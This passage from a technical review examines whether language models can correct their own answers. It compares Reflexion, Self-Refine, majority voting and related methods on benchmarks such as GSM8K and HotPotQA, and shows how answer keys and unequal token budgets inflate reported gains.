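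*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports HumanEval scores for two versions of Self-Refine. The version that always makes a second call to review its program scored 66.5%. The version that skips the review when the model's confidence is high scored 95.1%, but it skipped the review on 163 of the 164 problems and left the remaining program unchanged, so 95.1% is the score of its first drafts.

A comparison can also give one method more attempts than another. In *Turbo Harness*, the "Reflection" baseline is scored on the better of two attempts, while the paper's own method gets only one. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 75% of the time, even if the agent learns nothing. *Turbo Harness* acknowledges that its baselines differ in the number of model calls.

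*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* likewise counts a success on either attempt. If the reflection is empty, the second attempt is a plain ReAct retry, but any success is still credited to Reflexion. The paper gives a limit of 12 steps for each attempt in one place and 25 for the second attempt in another, so the second attempt may have had more than twice as many steps as the first.

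## Can a model correct itself when nobody tells it that it was wrong?

On HotPotQA, the Reflexion agent stopped retrying once its answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues tested models that had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. They used the same 100 HotPotQA questions as the Reflexion paper, along with GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models answered the HotPotQA questions from memory, without a search tool.

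The model answered each question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. It could repeat the last two steps once, so a question took up to five calls. GPT-3.5 answered every question in each set. GPT-4 was tested on random samples of 200 questions from the two larger sets to save money.

In one version of the experiment, the process ended once an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model reviewed every answer without the key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each version.

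| Model and test | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

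Self-correction raised every score, but only when the answers were checked against an answer key. Without the key, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first and 178 after reviewing its own work twice. The drop on HotPotQA is less certain because it amounts to six questions.

Some reviews did work. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first answered $18, because it removed a quarter of the guests and then also multiplied by 0.75. Its review wrongly blamed the 0.75 figure, which was given in the problem, but its new calculation reduced the number only once and reached the right answer, $24.

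But on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed about 16 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It kept its original answer on 74.7% of the problems and changed the other 330 or so, sometimes replacing one wrong answer with another. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They attribute the sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA to the wrong options, which are often loosely related to the question. In their view, this makes it easy for a model looking for a problem to switch to another option.

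### When a second look pays off

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly. When it revises, it fixes each wrong answer with probability w and spoils each right one with probability c. Its new accuracy is

p′ = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

and the change is

p′ − p = (1 − p)w − pc.

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − p)w > pc, or equivalently w/c > p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the model only has to be more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At GPT-4's starting accuracy on GSM8K, 0.955, w must be more than about 21 times c. Out of 1,000 problems, such a model starts with 955 right answers and 45 wrong ones. If it spoils 1% of the right ones, it has to fix more than 21% of the wrong ones to raise its accuracy.

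This partly explains why reviewing its answers can lower a strong model's score, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's result on HotPotQA. GPT-4 started at 49%, so its score would have risen slightly if it had been as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Its score fell, so it must have been more likely to spoil a right answer.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same formula and counts both kinds of change for 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (working out causes from correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The last two columns below, calculated from Zhang's counts, compare the ratio w/c that a model achieved with the ratio it needed to break even.

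| Model and test | First accuracy (%) | Fixed | Spoiled | w/c | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 96 of 463 | 40 of 2,807 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27 of 99 | 31 of 1,220 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
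| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and OLMo fixed 21%, yet Llama's accuracy fell and OLMo's rose, because Llama also changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, almost four times OLMo's rate. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25 points on GSM8K even though it changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, because few of its first answers were right. Its first score is very low for this model, so the first prompt or the limit on output length may have lowered it, and some of the "fixes" may be answers that the model completed only on a later attempt.

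### Why the answer key can't lower the score

If the process stops whenever an answer is right, the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. Then c is zero, and the change in accuracy is (1 − p)w, which cannot be negative. Accuracy could not fall even if the model replaced each rejected answer with a random one.

On CommonSenseQA, a guesser that picks at random from the remaining options after each rejection has a one-in-four chance of being right on the first retry and a one-in-three chance on the second, so it would fix half of the wrong answers. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with the key. Starting from GPT-4's, it would reach 91.0%, well above GPT-4's 85.5%. The gains with the key are therefore not evidence that either model found its mistakes.

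Kamoi and colleagues classify Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment as unrealistic because it relies on the answer key (oracle labels). They don't object to the ALFWorld and programming experiments, where the signal comes from a game or a code interpreter. Their objection applies to Reflexion's improvement over a single attempt, but not to its advantage over retrying without reflections, since both of those versions used the key.

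### Was the prompt to blame?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that Huang and colleagues had pushed the models into changing their answers. One of the original prompts included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose where a snake might be found in tall grass and correctly picked "field". When told to find problems, it wrote that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead whether its response was the most appropriate, it kept "field".

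Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts on six tests. The first set told the model to find problems, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided both words. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | First answer | Find problems | Correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
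| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

The wording of the prompt clearly matters. With the neutral prompts, all four models improved, but only by about one percentage point or less, and they needed three calls instead of one. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more correct answer out of 1,221.

Part of the benefit of self-review may come from reasoning that the first answer left out. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without a chain of thought. Asking it to reason about each answer and then judge it raised the score to 75.92%, the same as a single chain of thought with no review.

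Liu and colleagues also blame temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, with zero meaning greedy decoding. They argue that at higher settings, chance can flip a verdict of "correct" to "incorrect". They found this effect in GPT-3.5 but not in GPT-4 Turbo. Temperature can't explain all the earlier losses, since Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero and both still got worse.

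Huang and colleagues had also tried milder wording. The mildest of their three review prompts asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. With that prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and 41.5% after two. The other two prompts lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by up to 3.5 points and Llama 2's by more than 15 in the first round.

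The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. A neutral prompt makes a model less likely to abandon a right answer, so the large losses disappear, but it doesn't make the model much better at finding wrong answers. Zhang later found a similar pattern when eleven models revised the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell with all five, least with the neutral one. More forceful instructions to switch mainly made the models change more right answers to wrong ones.

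Another approach is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a separate classifier to predict whether a revision was worth making, based on signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only the selected ones left it unchanged. Training the classifier also requires questions with known answers, and Zhang describes the results as exploratory.

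### Tasks that suit self-correction

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues asked what the successful studies had in common. They first specified that in a fair test, the model must have the same resources for its first answer as for its correction. If a system searches the web only when it revises, any improvement may come from the search, which could have helped the first answer too. Running code is different, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

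By this standard, they found no reliable evidence in work up to May 2024 that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Correction did work in three situations:

- The system had reliable feedback from outside, for example from a code interpreter.
- Researchers had trained the model to correct answers, using a lot of data.
- The task was unusually easy to check. If the answer is a list of people born in a certain city, for instance, the model can check each name with a separate question.

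Kamoi and colleagues identify the feedback step as the bottleneck. For many reasoning problems, recognizing an error may not be easier than avoiding one, though correction is attractive because it seems to be. To check a long argument, a model may need the same knowledge that it lacked when it wrote the argument.

The clearest successes since then are on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. One of their tests was SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)". Setting A to false and B to true satisfies it, and anyone can confirm this by substituting the values. With many variables, a solution can be very hard to find but is still easy to check.

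On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model went from a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

Results were more mixed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. DeepSeek V3.1 improved on both the multiple-choice and open questions, and its score on the open ones rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. Stav and colleagues had other language models rate how easily each type of task could be checked. Tasks rated easier to check tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

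DeepSeek also improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, even though it changed almost two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. When the starting score is that low, a model has few right answers to lose, so even fairly random switching can raise the score. The gain is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek recognized its errors.

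These results contradict the claim that models can never correct themselves. But Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first answer, so it's unclear whether revision helped more than other uses of the extra computation would have.

### Finding an error and fixing one

A failed correction can mean that the model failed to find the error, or that it found the error but couldn't fix it. *RefineBench* separates the two with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. The model gets up to five turns, and without guidance it decides when to stop.

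The benchmark's creators tested 34 models, first with no feedback and then with a list of the requirements each answer had failed to meet. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Third turn, with feedback | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 21.2 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 55.7 | 70.5 |
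| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 77.7 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 94.3 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 87.9 | 94.7 |

Without feedback, most models' scores stayed the same or fell by up to 2.5 points over the five turns. Proprietary reasoning models did slightly better, with changes from −0.8 to +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score at 31.3%, but most of that came from its first answer. Some gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

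Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although more than two-thirds of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens in later turns than in the first. On one problem about throwing balls into boxes, it tried several approaches in the first turn, but by the third it was mainly confirming that its existing solution was consistent.

In another experiment, the models revised with the whole checklist but no explanation of how to meet it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2% instead of 4.6%. When models received only half of the requirements, they generally addressed those and still missed the others. Both results suggest that the models could make many of the needed corrections once they knew what was missing.

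Besides pointing out errors, however, the checklist describes what the graders want. The first prompt did not, so part of the gain probably comes from a fuller description of the task. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in Self-Refine's constrained writing task. The checklists also come largely from reference answers, so an item may give away part of the solution.

A comparison using real users' comments shows a smaller gap. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had two models revise flawed responses, with and without the user's comment. On natural conversations, the larger model resolved 70% of the problems on its own and 89% with the comment, while the smaller one resolved 26% and 53%. Because every response had a problem to fix, these rates correspond to w and don't show how often the models would have damaged a good response.

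Models may also overlook an error because it is in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical mistakes in two places. For example, the statement that 1 + 1 = 3 appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Fourteen open models without reasoning training often corrected the user's version and let their own stand. Tsui measured the gap as

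blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

and found an average of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge they needed but often didn't use it. Tsui links this to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake.

Planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui took mistakes that the models had made themselves and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting an answer as someone else's therefore helps only a little with the errors models make in practice. Self-Refine already does something similar when it shows the model its draft in a new prompt and asks for a critique.

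### Correct feedback that the model doesn't follow

Even with good feedback, a model may not produce the right answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on mathematics, science and knowledge questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The process stopped once the model being tested was right, so c was zero and accuracy could only rise.

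Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below what they would have scored if they had followed all the valid feedback. Explanations still helped Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when the feedback included them and 46.6% when the feedback only marked its answer as wrong.

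Each question in the science test GPQA has four options, so a model that tried a new one each time would be right by its fourth attempt. Maverick was told only that its answers were wrong, and it still had about 14% of the questions unsolved at the end. Jiang and colleagues report that models often returned to the same one or two options despite repeated rejection.

To find out whether poor explanations were responsible, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. Depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, o4-mini labelled 62.8% to 100% of these failures as cases where Claude did not follow clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the labels. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed improved the results but did not close the gap. The model's confidence,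 the length of the reasoning required and the familiarity of the topic didn't explain the failures, and different models got stuck on different questions.

These findings seem to conflict with the near-perfect guided scores on RefineBench. The feedback there usually specifies something the answer should contain, and the model can add it. In a mathematics problem with the answer hidden, a model that learns where it went wrong still has to work out the correct solution.

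Newer models follow precise instructions much better. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of words to include. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Averaged over three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B 17.4%. The tasks involve counting and rewording, so the best models' scores don't show whether they would follow a correct critique of a mathematical argument.

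Size alone didn't determine the results. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, ahead of the much larger Qwen3 32B at 56.0%. To rule out differences in the first draft, the researchers had pairs of models revise identical texts to an exact length. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the three models it was paired with. Some models hardly responded to the report. When told to make changes ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged.

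In most failed runs, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. For some of these runs, the researchers removed the earlier drafts and reports from the prompt, leaving the current draft and its list of violations. In the length task, this raised the chance of escaping the repetition on the next revision by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM-4, to 8.3%.

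## Which pattern does best on the same model and the same budget?

Another round of critique or another attempt uses tokens that could go to something else. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) measured this trade-off for five methods, all on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method beats on both accuracy and token use.) Simhadri counted every token a method read or wrote, including prompts, search results and critiques. Each method answered 500 questions from HotPotQA, 500 from FEVER and 1,015 from GSM8K, in three runs with different random seeds.

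All five methods build on a ReAct agent with at most seven steps, which can search Wikipedia on the first two tests and use a calculator on the third:

- ReAct makes one attempt.
- One-pass revision makes one attempt. A further call then checks the trajectory and rewrites the answer if it finds an error, using only evidence that is already there.
- Majority vote makes three attempts and takes the most common answer. On HotPotQA, the model first groups answers that mean the same thing.
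- Synthesis makes three attempts, and the model reads all of them and writes a final answer. Simhadri labels this self-consistency, but the model's judgement replaces the vote.
- Reflexion makes up to seven attempts, with a critique and a new plan between them. It stops as soon as an answer matches the answer key.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with average tokens per question in brackets.

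| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3 (9,162) | 62.2 (3,508) | 75.7 (3,720) |
| One-pass revision | 39.2 (12,399) | 63.7 (5,996) | 85.9 (4,752) |
| Majority vote | 44.4 (27,846) | 63.3 (10,752) | 79.2 (11,434) |
| Synthesis | 42.8 (35,398) | 66.7 (15,037) | 87.7 (13,945) |
| Reflexion | 46.0 (46,567) | 78.4 (18,715) | 84.7 (5,676) |

Reflexion scored highest on the two search tests but cost more than five times as much as ReAct. On GSM8K, revision and synthesis both scored higher than Reflexion, and neither had access to the answer key.

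Reflexion's lead over the majority vote on HotPotQA is only 1.6 points, and the vote's score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, so the two methods may be level. The vote also used 40% fewer tokens and no answer key. Simhadri writes that the sampling methods use even more tokens than Reflexion on HotPotQA, but the token counts show the opposite. The vote used about 3,100 extra tokens per question for each point it gained over ReAct, compared with 4,900 for Reflexion.

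Reflexion's token use also varies widely from task to task. In the run that Simhadri examined most closely, the median FEVER claim took 5,096 tokens, but the average was 16,656. The agent was right on its first attempt for the 40% of claims that used the fewest tokens. The 10% that used the most took between 38,000 and 111,000 tokens each, and the agent got only 24% of those right. On HotPotQA, the 10% of questions that used the most tokens took at least 147,000 each, and the agent got 8% of those right.

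None of the methods ran under a fixed limit on tokens. Simhadri plotted accuracy against token budget afterwards, by sorting each method's questions from fewest tokens used to most. A real system can't do this, because there is no way to tell how many tokens a question will use until it has been answered.

### Revising without a new search

One-pass revision raised the GSM8K score by 10.2 points for 28% more tokens, but it added only 0.9 points on HotPotQA and 1.5 on FEVER. Simhadri attributes the difference to what the trajectory contains. A mathematics problem states all the numbers, so the model can redo the calculation when it revises. In a search task, the missing fact is often on a page the agent never opened.

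For example, in the question about *Grown-Ups* and *'Allo 'Allo!*, a reviewer who saw only the first trajectory could have rejected "René Artois" but would have had no evidence for "Captain Hans Geering".

Simhadri also read a sample of failed trajectories, without counting the types of error. On HotPotQA, most failures came from repeating unhelpful searches or inventing facts that weren't in the search results. On FEVER, the agent often stopped too early and answered "not enough info". On GSM8K, it usually reached an answer but made a mistake in arithmetic or reasoning.

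The FEVER result is less reliable than it looks in the table. According to an appendix, revision got 381 of 500 claims right in one of the three runs, or 76%. Its reported average is 63.7%, and the reported spread between runs is too small to allow a run that good. The figures for the vote and for synthesis have the same problem. If the appendix is right, revision beat ReAct by about 13 points on FEVER in that run, and only HotPotQA would support the contrast between arithmetic and searching.

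This revision step is related to Self-Refine, but it runs only once, combines critique and rewriting in a single call, and starts from a trajectory that includes tool results. The 85.9% on GSM8K is therefore not a score for Self-Refine.

### Did the action format lower the mathematics score?

A ten-point gain from a model checking its own arithmetic is surprising, since Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 lost accuracy on GSM8K when it reviewed its answers. The most likely explanation is that ReAct's 75.7% was far below what Gemini 2.5 Flash could do. Mirzaei tested small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on 150 GSM8K problems. With a single chain of thought and no tools, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is much stronger than either, so many of its errors probably came from the ReAct procedure rather than the mathematics.

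Several details of Simhadri's set-up support this. The ReAct agent had about 0.16 failed calls per GSM8K problem, compared with 0.01 per question on the other two tests. Simhadri had switched off the model's built-in reasoning and capped each output at 512 tokens. An earlier GSM8K run had used a faulty stop sequence, the text at which the software cuts off the model's output. The gaps between the methods narrowed after Simhadri corrected it.

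The gains also support this. Revision gained 10.2 points and synthesis gained 12.0, and both end with a call in which the model can write its answer outside the format of thoughts and actions. The majority vote, which only counts answers from the ReAct attempts, gained 3.5 points, though a vote should also correct occasional arithmetic slips. Reflexion repeated the ReAct format on every attempt and gained less than a single revision, even with the answer key and up to seven attempts.

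The GSM8K column shows that a ReAct agent with a calculator was a poor way to do school mathematics with this model. It is weak evidence that revision finds errors in reasoning. Running a plain chain of thought on GSM8K would have settled the question, but Simhadri did not do this.

### How far retries go without any learning

Suppose that each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that something stops the process at the first success. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

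1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table compares this with a majority vote over the same five attempts, assuming that there is only one possible wrong answer.

| Success rate of one attempt | Five attempts with a perfect stop | Majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94.2% |

The agent learns nothing in either case. If it stops as soon as the answer key confirms an answer, the right answer has to appear only once, whereas in a vote it has to be the most common. A vote does better than the table shows if the wrong answers are scattered, but it still can't match stopping by the key. So it is unfair to compare Reflexion, when it stops by the key, with a vote that doesn't use the key.

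On a real benchmark, the formula overstates the effect of retries because some questions are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average is 30%, for which the formula gives 83.2% after five attempts. The true figure is 49.5%, because retries never help with the second half. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for independent attempts when applied to an average success rate. For a ReAct agent that starts at 38.3% and gets seven attempts, the limit is 96.6%, so Reflexion's 46.0% on HotPotQA is easily within the range that retries alone could reach.

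The direct test of reflections would be to let the ReAct agent retry with the answer key but without them. Simhadri did not run this test, but we can estimate the result roughly from the published counts. In one run on 500 HotPotQA questions, the single ReAct attempt solved 179 and the majority vote solved 200, with 155 in common. Using the answer key to choose the better of these two answers each time would have given 179 + 200 − 155 = 224 correct answers, compared with Reflexion's 221 in the same run. The four attempts behind the 224 used about 37,000 tokens per question at the average rates, less than Reflexion's 46,567. Extra attempts and an answer key could therefore explain all of Reflexion's gain on HotPotQA.

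Guessing could account for the more impressive-looking gain on FEVER, which has only three labels. Reflexion raised the score from 62.2% to 78.4% with up to six retries. An agent that picked at random between the two remaining labels after a wrong first answer would fix half of its errors on the second attempt, reaching 81.1%, and would reach 100% on the third. Even an agent with no memory, choosing at random among all three labels each time, would reach about 83% after two retries and 97% after six.

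Simhadri examined 97 of the most expensive failures on FEVER and tagged 84 as stuck on the same answer, so the agent must have kept returning to labels already marked wrong against the answer key. The 16-point gain doesn't show that reflection improves fact-checking, and a user without the key could not obtain it this way. Simhadri acknowledges that accuracy and cost would both be worse in practice, and presents the use of the key as a departure from the original Reflexion. But on HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues also used the key to decide when to stop.

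### Do plain retries rescue failed questions?

Shinn and colleagues reported that plain retries solved none of the HotPotQA questions that their agents had failed, even though they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which should produce some variety. This is surprising because their GPT-4 agent with ReAct had failed 61 of 100 questions. If each of these had only a 5% chance of success on one retry, the probability that all 61 would fail again is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4%. Either the agent could solve almost none of these questions without reflection, or its retries were nearly copies of the first attempt.

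Other teams found that retries do help, but by very different amounts. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gained 14 points over five attempts. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 with ReAct 50 attempts at each of 100 questions and counted a question as solved if any attempt matched the answer key. The score rose from 32% with one attempt to 38% with 50 and 42% with 250. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance of success on every question, 50 attempts would solve almost all of them, so most of the failures must have come from questions on which the agent had little or no chance.

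Zhou and colleagues list Reflexion at 51% on the same test, but they may not have run it themselves. The first version of Shinn and colleagues' paper also gave 51% in its abstract, and two other Reflexion scores match the original results exactly: 91.0% on HumanEval with GPT-4 and a 35% success rate on WebShop. Zhou and colleagues used 50 WebShop requests, so a single run couldn't produce 35%, which would be 17.5 successes. If they copied the HotPotQA score too, the prompts, model version and number of attempts may all differ from those of their ReAct runs, and the scores may not show that written lessons helped more than 200 extra attempts.

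Zhou and colleagues' own method, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), gives a cleaner comparison. The agent proposes several possible next actions at each step, scores them, and continues from the most promising one. When a branch ends in a wrong answer, the model writes a reflection that it can use on later branches. With GPT-3.5 and the answer key, LATS solved 63% of the HotPotQA questions with reflections and 58% without them. Reflection therefore added about five correct answers per 100 questions, far fewer than the 19 by which Reflexion supposedly beat ReAct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection help with many of the same questions.

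### Equal budgets on questions and mathematics

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, two years before Simhadri, that many prompting methods look good because they use more computation than the baseline. They gave each method up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. Self-consistency could use its budget on 20 chains of thought, and Reflexion on ten attempts with nine reflections between them. Each Reflexion attempt was a single call, so the model answered without searching.

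In one comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 100 questions from each of five datasets. Self-consistency beat Reflexion on GSM8K, competition mathematics, university-level problems that use theorems, and CommonSenseQA, and did about as well on HotPotQA. Self-consistency improved steadily as the budget grew, while Reflexion sometimes got worse.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues changed how Reflexion decided whether to stop. It beat self-consistency by a wide margin when it had an answer key, but with GPT-4 as the judge it did only slightly better than with a random judge. GPT-4 recognized 46.1% of its wrong answers on competition mathematics, 15.6% on GSM8K and 2.9% on HotPotQA. A system that relies on this judge will submit about 97% of its wrong HotPotQA answers without a retry, so it hardly differs from a single chain of thought.

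Wang and colleagues found that extra votes lowered accuracy on questions where the most common answer was wrong. The overall score still rises because the most common answer is right on most questions in a dataset.

That study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no error bars, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Mirzaei repeated the comparison with 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and included Self-Refine as originally described. Mirzaei sampled 16 chains of thought per question and took votes over subsets of them to measure self-consistency's accuracy at different token budgets. Each method could then be compared with self-consistency at the same budget. For example, Self-Refine with the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1,374 tokens per GSM8K problem, while a single chain took 285, so the fair comparison is a vote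 over about five chains.

In the table, "forced Reflexion" is Mirzaei's variant that always reflects and retries three times. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Qwen2.5 model and test | One chain | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
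| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

In five of the six settings, three rounds of Self-Refine produced exactly as many correct answers as a single chain but used roughly five to six times as many tokens. Voting with the same number of tokens scored between two and seven points higher than the single chain. In 36 comparisons across seven methods, no method was reliably better than voting, and ten comparisons showed a method that was reliably worse. Two of those ten results remained after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

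Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the model wrote. Self-Refine would look worse if the count included input, because the model keeps rereading its drafts. But the limit of 1,024 tokens per output put Self-Refine at a disadvantage, because it cut off some long solutions and voting can still work when a few chains are lost. On the MATH-500 problems that every method finished, the 7-billion-parameter model's shortfall with Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5. The study also covers only mathematics and small models, and voting isn't an option for most of the tasks on which Self-Refine did well in 2023, such as rewriting a review.

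Another of Mirzaei's experiments tested judging separately from sampling. When the 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of eight of its own solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it got 52.0% correct. Taking the most common answer among the same eight gave 69.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1.3 points. But on Simhadri's GSM8K problems, the model's synthesis beat the vote by 8.5 points. A synthesis call can work out a new answer rather than choose an existing one, which would help a lot if the action format had made many of the original answers wrong.

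A vote needs at least three chains, so it can't match the budget of a check that uses very few tokens. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, a single review of each GSM8K answer used 1.4 times the tokens of a direct answer. It fixed five answers and broke one, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The review usually just confirmed the answer and averaged 39 tokens. On HumanEval, the same kind of review used 2.7 times the tokens of a direct answer, fixed four programs and broke 51.

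### Retries on programming tasks

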